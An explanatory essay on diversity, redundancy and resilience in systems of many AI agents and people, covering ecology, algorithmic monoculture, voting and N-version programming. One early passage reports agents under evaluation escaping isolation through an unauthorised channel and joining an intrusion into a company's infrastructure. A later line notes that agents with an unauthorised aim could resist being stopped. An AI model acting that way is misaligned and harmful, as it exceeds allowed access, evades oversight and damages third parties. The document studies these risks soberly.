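# Diversity, redundancy and resilience as design targets for systems of many AI agents and people

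## What diversity, redundancy and resilience mean in a system of many agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps by reading files, running code, sending messages and choosing its next action. Organisations increasingly run agents in groups, often made up of copies of one model or of a few similar models. Diversity, redundancy and resilience, as used here, are properties of the whole group, so testing one member alone will not reveal them. Yet most testing is done that way. The Cooperative AI Foundation noted in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that developers test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact with one another.

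### The systems in question

The simplest case is a team of agents working on one task, such as writing a piece of software. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, built teams of nine agents, all running on the same model. One agent, the project manager, read the task, split it into eight parts and gave each part to a coder. The coders shared a folder of files but could not message one another in the basic set-up.

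Decisions can also form a system when nobody has put the agents in a team. Suppose that many employers in a city screen applicants with software from one vendor. Each employer decides separately, yet an applicant whom the software marks down gets the same answer from all of them. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) call this situation algorithmic monoculture and hypothesize that it makes outcomes homogeneous. Two of the co-authors defined the term differently in an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). Kathleen Creel described a sector in which one algorithm dominates, while Sarah Bana included any case in which algorithms produce similar outcomes, even a simple rule that applicants need a degree. The narrower sense is the useful one for AI agents. In that sense, a monoculture is a situation in which many decisions or agents depend on the same model or on very similar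 ones.

People who work with AI are as much a part of the system as the software is. For example, a caseworker signs off letters that a model has drafted, or a radiologist reads scans on which a model has already marked suspicious spots. The person's mistakes may come to depend on the model's. A radiologist who looks hardest at the marked spots will tend to miss what the model missed.

Agents that are meant to work separately can become a single system with properties that nobody chose. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents were taking part in separate internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, which intended them to work in isolation. As Törnberg (2026) recounts in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, they found an unauthorised channel, used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into the infrastructure of Hugging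 Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Four terms that come apart

Diversity is how much the members of a system differ. The term means little unless the writer specifies whether they differ in provider, training, output, behaviour or errors. Two agents from rival companies can make the same mistakes, and two copies of one model can produce very different prose if their instructions differ.

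Redundancy means that more than one component can do the same job, so that another can take over from one that fails, or outvote it. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical engineering, allows these components to be "identical or diverse" in its online vocabulary (Electropedia, *redundancy*, 2014), so ten copies of one model can be redundant without being diverse. The entry also requires each component to be able to do the job whatever state the others are in. How much redundancy a group has therefore depends on the fault. Ten copies meet the requirement when a server crashes, because nine carry on, but not when a misleading document fools the model, because it is likely to fool all ten.

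In engineering, a common cause is a single fault, input or supplier that makes several components fail at once. Electropedia's *diversity* (2014) describes diversity as a defence specifically against common causes. Electropedia's *diverse redundancy* (2015) covers combining diversity with redundancy by using different designs or resources to do the same job. It refers to N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately.

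A group can also be diverse without any redundancy. Suppose one company's model plans a team's work, another's writes the code and a third's runs the tests. If the third model fails, the tests don't get run. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a paper that applies cybernetics (the study of control and feedback) to AI agents, treats overlap between agents as a source of reliability and separate abilities as a source of coverage, and recommends roles that give the most variety without redundant overlap. Followed strictly, that advice would leave only one agent in each role. Coral reefs can have the same problem. More than 3,000 species of fish live on and around the reefs of the Indo-Pacific, but in *Limited functional redundancy in high diversity systems*, Bellwood, Hoey and Choat documented changes in how reefs function across whole regions after people overfished one species, the giant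 humphead parrotfish. Each of these fish eats over five tonnes of reef a year, and the other species evidently did not take over that role.

Robustness and resilience are harder to separate. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards institute is now revising, describes a robust system as one that maintains its performance in many different circumstances, including uses its makers did not foresee. It defines resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". A single, thoroughly tested model may be very robust but have no backup, so the service stops when its provider has an outage. A mediocre agent that crashes every week can be part of a resilient service if it saves its work and someone restarts it within minutes. That service runs one copy of one model, so it recovers well without diversity or redundancy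 among its agents.

The same NIST text also calls a system resilient if it can keep functioning under change and, when necessary, degrade "safely and gracefully". Returning to normal is different from carrying on in a changed state, and a usable definition has to cover both. Resilience is therefore the ability of a system to keep working through a disturbance, recover from it and adapt to it.

### What ecology contributed

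Holling (1973) distinguished between those two achievements in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, the paper that brought resilience into ecology. He used "stability" for a system's ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He used "resilience" for persistence, meaning how much change a system can absorb while the relationships among its parts stay the same.

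Holling's best example is the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks the forests of eastern Canada. It is very rare between outbreaks. When a run of dry years coincides with mature stands of fir, its predators can no longer control its numbers and it destroys much of the fir, which has happened six times since the early 1700s. This gives spruce and birch room to grow, which the fir would otherwise crowd out. Enough trees die to make the insect population collapse, and young fir grows back. The forest is very unsteady, yet the outbreaks allow all of its species to persist. The Great Lakes fisheries, by contrast, gave high catches for a long time, then several fish populations dropped suddenly and showed no sign of returning even after the fishing eased.

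Holling explains that a system keeps to its usual pattern within a range of conditions and settles into a different pattern once something pushes it past the edge of that range. A good record inside the range is weak evidence of how far the system is from the edge. NIST's "return to normal function" is closer to what Holling called stability, so NIST and Holling use "resilience" for two different design targets.

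Thirty years later Elmqvist, Folke and colleagues (2003), in *Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience*, asked which differences among species protect an ecosystem, a question Holling's account leaves open. Their answer was response diversity, which they defined as differences in how species that do the same job react to the same environmental change. On a coral reef, for example, small territorial fish and sea urchins graze algae on their own patches, while schools of larger fish graze it over a much wider area. A local storm may kill the animals that cannot move away, but the roaming fish go on grazing (Walker, Crépin and colleagues, *Response diversity as a sustainability strategy*). The roaming fish protect the reef in this case because they both eat algae and survive the storm. Nash, Graham and colleagues (2016), in *Herbivore cross-scale redundancy supports response diversity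 and promotes coral reef resilience*, likewise state that redundancy adds to resilience if the species that share a job respond to disturbance in different ways.

Much apparent variety fails this test. As an example of what they call false response diversity, Walker and colleagues describe fishing communities that guard against bad years by also selling and repairing fishing gear. That trade depends on the fish too, so it offers no protection when the stock collapses. They also note that before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, each bank had spread its own risks, but many used similar models to do it, and the sector as a whole became more uniform. Firms that all buy agents from the same two AI providers could likewise each have a variety of agents but differ little from one another.

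In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) apply the idea to AI. They write that an extra model that reproduces the others' errors adds only "nominal redundancy", and that counting agents, providers or model families is a poor guide to the danger. Species differ because they evolved under different pressures, whereas AI developers have commercial reasons to copy whatever works. This limits the analogy, but the logic of the definition does not depend on biology.

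Whether resilience is good depends on what it preserves. Walker and colleagues stress that response diversity can keep a bad state going as readily as a good one. A group of agents that has settled on an unauthorised aim may also be resilient, which would make it harder for people to stop.

### A worked example: three reviewers

Three reviewers check applications, and the majority decides whether to accept or reject. Each reviewer is wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, meaning that one reviewer's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³, or 0.1%. The majority is therefore wrong on 2.8% of cases, compared with 10% for a single reviewer.

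Now suppose all three reviewers consult the same register, which misleads all of them on 5% of cases, and each reviewer's overall error rate is still 10%. Each then errs on 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%, of the remaining cases. If these errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.8% of those cases, and its overall error rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8%.

| | Independent errors | Common cause on 5% of cases |
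|---|---|---|
| One reviewer wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Majority of five wrong | 0.9% | 5.1% |

An auditor who examined the reviewers one by one would find the same 10% in both columns. Hiring two more reviewers (bottom row) cuts the error rate by about two thirds when errors are independent, but hardly helps when they have the common cause. No number of reviewers who use that register will bring the error rate below 5%.

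The faulty register also makes dissent rarer when the decision is wrong. When errors are independent, one of the three reviewers dissents in 27 of every 28 wrong decisions, so a supervisor who rechecked every split decision would see nearly all the wrong ones. With the faulty register, about seven in eight wrong decisions are unanimous. These figures illustrate Törnberg's warning that agreement among agents may be little evidence of anything if they share models, training data and errors.

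Replacing the reviewers with models from three different companies would not change the 5%, because all three would still read the same register. Adding a second register would help. In Elmqvist and colleagues' terms, the reviewers have to differ in how they respond to the disturbance that matters.

### Why these properties need proxies

The figures in the table are easy to compute because the example specifies how the errors arise, which is not given for real agents. Each of the properties above needs a proxy, something measurable that stands in for a property that can't be measured directly, though the reason differs slightly for each.

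In principle, researchers can test whether agents fail independently by counting how often they fail together, but joint failures are rare. If all three reviewers err together on 0.1% of cases, a trial of 1,000 cases with known answers will contain one such failure on average. Many real tasks have no known answers. Researchers therefore use indirect measures, such as how often two models give the same wrong answer on a public test, or how similar their writing is.

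Resilience is even harder to measure, because it concerns disturbances that may not have happened yet. Carpenter, Westley and Turner (2005), in *Surrogates for resilience of social-ecological systems*, attribute part of the difficulty to the thresholds between one stable pattern and another, which anyone measuring resilience would have to locate. The direct way to find a threshold is to cross it, and few operators would try that on a hospital's triage system. They can run drills on a copy and time the recovery, but a drill covers only the disturbances that somebody thought of. Walker and colleagues doubt that numerical metrics are much use for response diversity, since the weak point may be a different attribute under each disturbance. A resilience score makes sense only after someone has answered the question they quote, "resilience of what to what".

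A proxy can also fail to track the property it is meant to measure. The number of providers is the easiest proxy to check, but three reviewers from three companies would pass that check even if they all relied on the same faulty register.

### Four views of what to aim for

Writers on these systems disagree about which property designers should aim for, though many hold more than one of these views. One view is that diversity itself should be the target. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) presents groups of differing agents as the source of innovation and a hedge against error, and Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, show that a shared algorithm can worsen decisions overall even when it is the more accurate choice for each user. A second view, shared by Tieman and Markou, is that components should fail independently, and that other differences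 are valuable only to the extent that they bring this about. A third emphasizes how a group of people, machines or both prepares for a disruption, recovers and changes afterwards. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024) take this view in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* and propose a score for it. The fourth is that one good system, with someone clearly answerable for it, can serve better than many. Srinivasan and colleagues provide some support for this, since their teams did worse on safety in most tests than a single agent running on the same model.

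Much of the disagreement is about facts. If models fail together mainly because some tasks are hard for every model, replacing one model with another will do little, and the effort may be better spent on recovery. If they fail together because they share training data or methods, a different model could help, but only if someone can measure the relevant difference before the failure occurs. The case for many agents also depends on whether agents that talk to one another catch mistakes or pass them on, and on whether a person in the system judges independently or only approves the agents' judgement. A buyer or regulator who chooses diversity, redundancy or resilience as a target also has to be able to write it into a requirement and check that a supplier has met it.

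## The view that diversity itself should be the target

Writers who want diversity for its own sake give three reasons. First, many separate judges may make better choices overall than one good algorithm that everybody shares. Second, if systems differ, someone wrongly rejected by one can still succeed with another. Third, a mixed group may search more widely and cope better with change. It is possible to accept one of these reasons without accepting the others. Manish Raghavan, for example, co-wrote the main paper on how sharing an algorithm can lead to worse choices, but in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) find the argument about exclusion unconvincing.

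### Welfare: how a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

The familiar complaint about monoculture comes from farming, where a field of one crop does well until a disease kills all of it. Kleinberg and Raghavan asked whether a shared algorithm can do harm even without a comparable shock.

In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. A firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a ranking from a vendor. The firms' own rankings are independent of each other, but if both firms buy from the vendor, they get the same list. The firms then hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available on its list. Welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

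Suppose three candidates, Ana, Ben and Cleo, are worth 100, 50 and 0. The rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard way to generate imperfect rankings, which divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor for each pair in the wrong order. The factor is 2 for a firm's own ranking and 2.2 for the algorithm's. A firm's own ranking then puts Ana first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm's does so 60.2% of the time, so the algorithm is the better choice for a firm hiring alone. With two firms, the expected value of a firm's hire is as follows.

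| | Rival ranks for itself | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks for itself | 62.07 | 61.35 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.08 | 61.94 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. So both use it, and each ends up with 61.94, slightly less than the 62.07 each would have had if the algorithm didn't exist. Kleinberg and Raghavan liken this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

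The loss arises at the second hire. If the first firm overlooks Ana because of a mistake in its own ranking, the second firm ranks the candidates separately and may well pick her. When both use the algorithm, the second firm chooses from the same ranking, including its mistakes. Nobody hires Ana in 12.4% of cases with the shared algorithm, compared with 11.6% when the firms rank separately. The highest total in the table is 125.43, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its own judgement. The total is 124.15 if neither uses the algorithm and 123.88 if both do.

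In this example, though, the trap exists only if the algorithm puts Ana first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If the algorithm is less accurate, a firm whose rival uses it does better to keep its own ranking, and if it is more accurate, the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of the second look.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a trap exists for any level of private accuracy if two conditions hold. One, which they call a preference for the first position, is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on a list is worth more on average than the second person on that list. Equivalently, the firm hiring second does better with a new, independent ranking than with a copy of its rival's. The other condition, a preference for weaker competition, is that the firm hiring second does better if its rival's ranking was less accurate,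 because a less accurate rival leaves more good people behind.

Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. With three candidates, they also hold if each ranking comes from the true values plus Gaussian or Laplacian noise. But with 15 candidates and Laplacian noise, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case in which the second firm did better with a copy. In Plackett-Luce, another standard model, a copy is worth exactly as much as a fresh ranking of equal accuracy, so monoculture has no effect. Whether a shared algorithm lowers welfare therefore depends on the detailed pattern of its mistakes, which an employer would have to estimate and then test by simulation.

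The losses in their examples are mostly small. With three firms and four candidates whose values lie between 0 and 1, each firm gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another example, the loss is about 4%. They can construct worse cases, in which some workers cost more than they produce and the total is positive without the shared algorithm but negative with it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

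Peng and Garg proved a stronger result, summarised by Hedden and Raghavan. In their model, many firms score every candidate, and a candidate gets a job if at least one score exceeds a shared threshold. As the number of firms grows, the probability that only the best candidates find jobs approaches one, whereas a single imperfect algorithm keeps making mistakes however many firms use it. The result holds only if very large scoring errors are rare. If they are common enough, a candidate's highest score mostly reflects luck, and hiring becomes effectively random when there are many firms.

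Both models also assume that separate judges make independent errors. Hedden and Raghavan consider this implausible, since managers share biases and algorithms share training data. This seriously limits the welfare argument as a case for diversity in general, because another judge helps only if it is likely to catch what the earlier one missed.

### Exclusion: the same person shut out everywhere

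A monoculture could raise the average quality of hires and still do serious harm to one applicant. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors have developed this objection, which Hedden and Raghavan call the most prominent.

On this account, employers don't owe applicants an efficient method of selection. If one employer's software marks down CVs with unusual layouts because of an accident in its training data, a good applicant loses a job for a silly reason, but she can apply elsewhere. If every firm uses that software, the same accident shuts her out of a large part of working life. Harm on that scale needs a justification, which a meaningless criterion can't provide, and even a criterion that serves the employers well may not be enough. The wrong, on this view, lies in the repeated rejection, so making the algorithm less arbitrary would not fully fix it.

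An algorithm can pass a common fairness test by having equal error rates for men and women, yet misjudge the same few individuals at every firm. Competition between vendors may not prevent this, because rival algorithms trained on the same data can learn the same accidental patterns. Creel proposes that firms randomise. Often several models are about equally accurate but wrong about different people, and if firms choose among them at random, fewer people will be misjudged by every firm.

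Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned the worry into a measurement. They take the share of people whom every system fails and divide it by the share one would expect if the systems failed independently, which is the product of their separate failure rates:

H = (share of people failed by all k systems) ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ is the failure rate of system 1, and so on. A "failure" can be an error or a rejection. The value is 1 if the systems fail independently, and higher if they fail the same people more often than they would by chance.

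*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three companies consider the same ten excellent candidates and each wrongly rejects two. If all three reject the same two people, the share of candidates rejected by all three is 0.2. The expected share is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, so H, the ratio of the two, is 25. If each company rejects a different pair, each still has an error rate of 20%, but nobody is rejected by all three and H is 0.

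Toups and colleagues also had data on commercial systems in use between 2020 and 2022. On one set of 2,000 spoken commands, the error rates of services from Microsoft, IBM and Google were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on the same 53 or so commands. They actually failed together on about 258 (12.9%), which makes H about 4.9. Their figures for eleven datasets of speech, text and images give values of H from about 3 to about 260.

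That range shows a weakness in the ratio. Its maximum depends on how accurate the systems are. Three identical systems overlap totally in their failures, yet H is 100 if each is wrong 10% of the time and 6.25 if each is wrong 40% of the time. The value of about 260 comes from a dataset on which all three services failed together on 1% of recordings. Comparisons of two markets should therefore also include the raw share of people failed by every system. The ratio also can't be used to tell why failures coincide, since some cases may be hard for any system.

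The way the services improved is stronger evidence for the exclusion argument. On average, cases that both rivals got wrong made up 27% of those on which a service could have improved, but only 10% of its actual improvement. In one comparison, Amazon's sentiment analysis service corrected 303 of its earlier mistakes, none of which were cases that both rivals had got wrong. So improvements in individual products mostly helped people who already had a product that worked.

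Whether shared components cause the overlap is less clear. Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of simple models either on the same records or on separate records from the same source. Training on the same records usually raised H but hardly changed the error rates. They also found much more overlap for individuals than for racial groups, which supports the point about fairness tests. But when they built image classifiers on a shared foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks), the classifiers had less overlap than ones trained from scratch on a narrow set of celebrity photographs. They conjecture that the shared model's much broader training data kept the classifiers from learning the quirks of the photographs. If so, a shared component can sometimes reduce exclusion.

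Hedden and Raghavan's main reply is that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people will go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. This reply doesn't apply to speech recognition, where a service can understand one more person without making anyone else worse off.

### Search: keeping more than one idea alive

Hedden and Raghavan think the objection about exploration may be the most compelling one against monoculture. Suppose a platform always recommends whichever option has the best record so far. A good option that has an unlucky start will drop out of the recommendations. In a monoculture, everybody then stops trying it at the same time, so its record never recovers.

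Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 people who chose in turn between two options of unknown quality. The people either shared one record of past results or belonged to separate groups, each with its own record. The more groups there were, the less often the combined results pointed to the worse option. They also prove that separate groups have this advantage whenever the series of choices is long enough. The advantage is only useful if somebody eventually combines the records, and it shrinks when platforms deliberately show some uncertain options, as Netflix and LinkedIn do.

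*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* makes a much broader case, arguing that groups of differing agents are more likely than any single superintelligent model to make deep scientific breakthroughs, for three reasons. Such groups cover more of the possible solutions, are slower to settle on an answer that looks good early on, and can divide up aims that are hard to combine, with some members checking carefully while others pursue long shots.

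The paper illustrates the danger of settling too early with the history of stomach ulcers. For decades, researchers disagreed about whether excess acid or bacterial infection caused them. In 1954 an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea. A few kept working on it, and in the 1980s they produced strong evidence that bacteria were to blame. A more uniform profession might have lost the right answer. The example is a good one, but it was chosen with hindsight and leaves out the minority ideas that took years of work and turned out to be wrong.

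The paper is fairly strict about which AI systems are diverse enough. Many current models use a "mixture of experts", in which each piece of text passes through only some of the model's internal parts. These models don't qualify, because the parts learn together and share blind spots. Telling one model to criticise its own work isn't enough either, since a critic with the same knowledge gap will overlook the same mistake. Yet the paper also recommends giving copies of one model different roles, such as economist and political theorist, to create variety. These roles may well lead the copies to consider different things, but by the paper's own reasoning they can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. For that, the paper proposes using models with different training data or internal designs.

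It also argues that AI teams avoid most of the problems that diversity causes among people, such as friction between colleagues. The paper bases its case on the history of science and on models of research communities, and it reports no experiments of its own with AI teams. The teams that Srinivasan and colleagues built did worse on safety than a single agent, which suggests that the paper's claim about AI teams is too optimistic.

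### Hong and Page's theorem

The mathematical support for the search argument comes from a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, often summed up as "diversity trumps ability". *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* takes it to show that diverse groups can be expected to outperform groups of experts on sufficiently difficult problems, but Hong and Page proved a more limited result.

In their set-up, the members of a group take turns improving a solution until none can improve it further. Suppose there are four possible answers, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Solver P can get from 1 or 2 to 4, but is stuck at 3. Solver Q can get from 3 to 4, but is stuck at 1 and 2. From a random starting point, P averages 3.75 points and Q averages 2.75, so P is the better solver. Two copies of P still average 3.75, because both are stuck at 3, but P and Q together always reach 4.

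The theorem generalises this example under four assumptions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver finds the best answer from every starting point.
- For every answer short of the best, some solver in the population can improve on it.
- One type of solver has the highest average score, with no ties.

A large enough random group will then almost certainly contain every type of solver, so it can't get stuck short of the best answer. Suppose a second group of the same size is made up of the top performers from a far larger pool. If that pool is large enough, it will contain enough copies of the best type to fill the whole group. These copies all get stuck in the same places, so the random group does better.

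The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem has hardly any mathematical content and cannot support conclusions about diversity in human groups. The result follows mostly from its assumptions. One of them guarantees that someone can always make progress, and the "best" group loses only because its members are all identical.

This criticism seems right about the conclusions people have drawn for human teams, since the ten best engineers in a country are not clones of one another. It has less force for AI agents, because a company that runs ten copies of the top-ranked model has built the group that loses in the theorem. The doubtful assumption in this case is that whenever the best model gets stuck, some other available model can improve its answer. Hong and Page also assume that the group can tell when a new answer is better than the old one, but for agents doing open-ended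 work this can be as hard as finding the answer.

### Adaptation: the narrowing gap

*The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) tested whether agents that can behave differently cope better with a disruption. The agents were simulated robots that learned by trial and error. In the Dynamic Passage task, two robots of different sizes, joined by a link, had to get through two gaps in a wall. Some pairs had to share a single policy, the rule that turns what a robot observes into an action, while in other pairs each robot could learn its own.

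At first both gaps were wide enough for either robot, and both kinds of pair learned the task. At training iteration 100, one gap became too narrow for the larger robot, and the success rate of both kinds of pair fell to about half. Over the next 600 iterations, the robots with separate policies learned to send the larger one through the larger gap, but the pairs with a shared policy never did. At iteration 700 the gap widened again and both kinds of pair returned to full performance, so their scores alone would have suggested that they were equally good. When the gap narrowed again at iteration 900, the pairs with separate policies kept their full performance, while the others fell back to their level after the first disruption.

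The robots with separate policies had kept a skill that they did not need while both gaps were wide. Bettini and colleagues measured diversity by how differently two robots would act in the same situation. By that measure, the pair stayed diverse between the disruptions, with no visible benefit to its scores. An operator who trimmed the system for efficiency during that period might well have removed the difference that later protected it.

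When the first disruption struck, the robots with separate policies were behaving almost identically, and it hurt them as much as it hurt the other robots. They did better afterwards because they were free to become different and had hundreds of iterations to do it. The experiment is therefore better evidence for keeping the ability to diversify than for having diverse behaviour in place beforehand.

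It is also unclear how far the result applies to language-model agents. In this experiment, a shared policy makes both robots do the same thing whenever they observe the same thing. Copies of a language model don't have this limitation, because an operator can tell one copy that it is the large robot. In another task, four agents had to find food at the ends of four corridors, and Bettini and colleagues gave each agent with a shared policy a number to tell it apart from the others. The numbers let these agents take on different roles, but they still learned more slowly and found less food than agents whose diversity the researchers had set at a high level.

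In two-a-side simulated football without kicking, teams with a moderate amount of enforced diversity won more often than teams with less or more. In the five-a-side game with kicking, teams whose diversity had no upper limit failed to learn the task because the players could not share basic skills that they all needed. Anyone who adopts diversity as a target therefore has to choose a level, and the best level varied between versions of the game.

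How the members are connected matters too. Hein and Bongard (2026), in *Environmental resilience via morphological diversity within machines*, simulated 100 small machines made of springs, each with a different body, and trained them to travel across flat ground. They then trained connectors to join the machines in pairs, and tested the pairs in 12 unfamiliar environments, including ice, sand and slopes, with no further training. The pairs that did best on average combined two different bodies with a weak connector trained on mixed pairs. Pairs with strong connectors did poorly, whether or not their bodies differed. Connectors trained only on identical pairs could not make use of the differences between bodies in mixed pairs. Hein and Bongard conclude that internal diversity can prepare a machine for surprises, but stress that diversity alone is not enough. Spring machines are very different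 from software agents, but agents that have only worked with copies of themselves could plausibly have similar trouble when a different model joins.

### Insurance against the unforeseen

These experiments all test diversity against disturbances the researchers chose. Feldman, Dant and Lutters (2018), in *Disrupting the Coming Robot Stampedes*, argue that diversity is most valuable against disturbances nobody has thought of. They imagine thousands of identical self-driving cars fleeing a wildfire near Los Angeles. The police have closed the motorway, and the routing software finds a clear road that leads into the flames. None of the cars has learned to recognise a sheet of fire, so they all drive in. In a second version, a few of the cars are a cheap, badly made model. One of these breaks down in the heat and blocks the road, so the software sends the other cars another way.

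The strongest reason for treating diversity itself as the target is that engineers may not know which fault to expect. Engineers who do know need only components that respond to that fault differently. Without that knowledge, they can't choose the difference that will matter, so a broad mixture serves as a hedge. Feldman and colleagues accept that such a mixture reduces efficiency, and suggest rules modelled on antitrust law to guarantee a minimum number of independent systems in areas such as transport.

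Their story also shows how much such a hedge depends on luck. They describe the cheap car as terrible, notorious for breaking down and known to hit pedestrians. It saves lives because it happens to stop on the road into the fire, but it could as easily have stopped on the only road out.

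## The view that failure independence should be the target

Reliability engineers value a difference between two components only so far as it stops them failing on the same inputs. A broad mixture of components may or may not contain one that survives an unexpected fault. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991) states that redundancy in software is valuable only to the extent that design faults cause independent failures. Tieman and Markou apply this reasoning to language models, but engineers had worked out most of it by the end of the 1980s.

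### Several programs from one specification

Spare hardware protects a machine because parts wear out at different times, but spare copies of a program all contain the same mistakes. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams separately write a program to the same requirements in an attempt to avoid shared mistakes. All the versions run on each input, and a voting program compares their outputs and passes on the majority answer.

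If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, they would produce a wrong majority on only about three inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), list the benefits that people expected from this. Engineers could test two versions by running them against each other, without working out the right outputs. Each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. Someone had also suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

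Real systems already relied on the idea. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by too much. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways also ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. Both systems had a safe fallback, so they did not need a correct majority, but if both programs made the same mistake at once, no disagreement would appear.

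Knight and Leveson suspected that people make mistakes in the same places even when they work alone. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

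Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of the inputs. But they failed together substantially more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight failed at once. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Vague requirements are unlikely to be the main explanation, since Knight and Leveson had rewritten the requirements document after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. They concluded that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming as if the versions failed independently, but not that the method was useless.

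### Why separate work does not give separate failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why this should be expected. They considered everyone who might be given the job of writing the program, and measured the difficulty of each input x by θ(x), the share of these people whose program would fail on x.

Now pick two of these people at random and have them work separately. On a particular input x, the chance that both programs fail is θ(x) × θ(x). To get the overall chance of a joint failure, average this over all the inputs that the programs will meet. The average of a squared quantity always equals the square of its average plus its variance, so:

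P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is the rate of joint failure that independence would predict. The variance is the part due to shared difficulty, which arises because some inputs are hard for everyone. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. If one program fails on an input, that is evidence that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too, even if the two programmers never influenced each other.

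Suppose half the inputs are easy, with a failure rate of 5%, and half are hard, with a failure rate of 60%. The average failure rate is 32.5%, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.325², or 10.6%, of inputs. In fact they both fail on 0.25% of the easy inputs and 36% of the hard ones, or 18.1% overall. The formula gives the same answer: 0.105625 + 0.075625 = 0.18125.

Voting does badly in this example.

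| | If failures were independent | With easy and hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One version wrong | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Two versions both wrong | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| Majority of three wrong | 24.8% | 32.8% |
| Majority of five wrong | 19.8% | 34.2% |

A vote among three versions is slightly less accurate than a single version, and a vote among five is worse still. Most programmers get hard inputs wrong, so adding versions makes the vote more likely to repeat their mistake. With a very large number of versions, the error rate would approach 50%, because the vote would be right on every easy input and wrong on every hard one. This happens only because the failure rate on hard inputs is above one half. If it were below one half, voting would help on both kinds of input, though still by less than independence predicts.

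The formula is more useful as a warning than for calculation. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the model as essentially conceptual, because everything in it depends on a variance that is difficult to estimate. The paper also treats the model as a reason to stop using the simple probability models that have had some success with hardware. Independence is also hard to test directly when the programs are very reliable. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the level of reliability that life-critical systems require. If two programs each fail on one input in 100,000, independence predicts one joint failure in ten billion inputs. A billion tests without a joint failure would still be compatible with a rate about 30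 times as high.

### Methods that fail in different places

Eckhardt and Lee draw all the programmers from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the versions to come from different methods of development, each of which may find different inputs hard. With methods A and B, the formula becomes:

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

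The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Suppose method A fails on 5% of the first half of the inputs and 60% of the second half, and method B does the reverse. Each method fails on 32.5% of inputs overall, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on about 10.6% of inputs. Instead, both fail on only 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%, without either method being more accurate.

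So independence is a benchmark, not the best possible result. An engineer who can choose the methods should look for ones with opposite weaknesses. The theory doesn't provide a way to find them, and an obvious difference, such as a new programming language, may not change which inputs are hard.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

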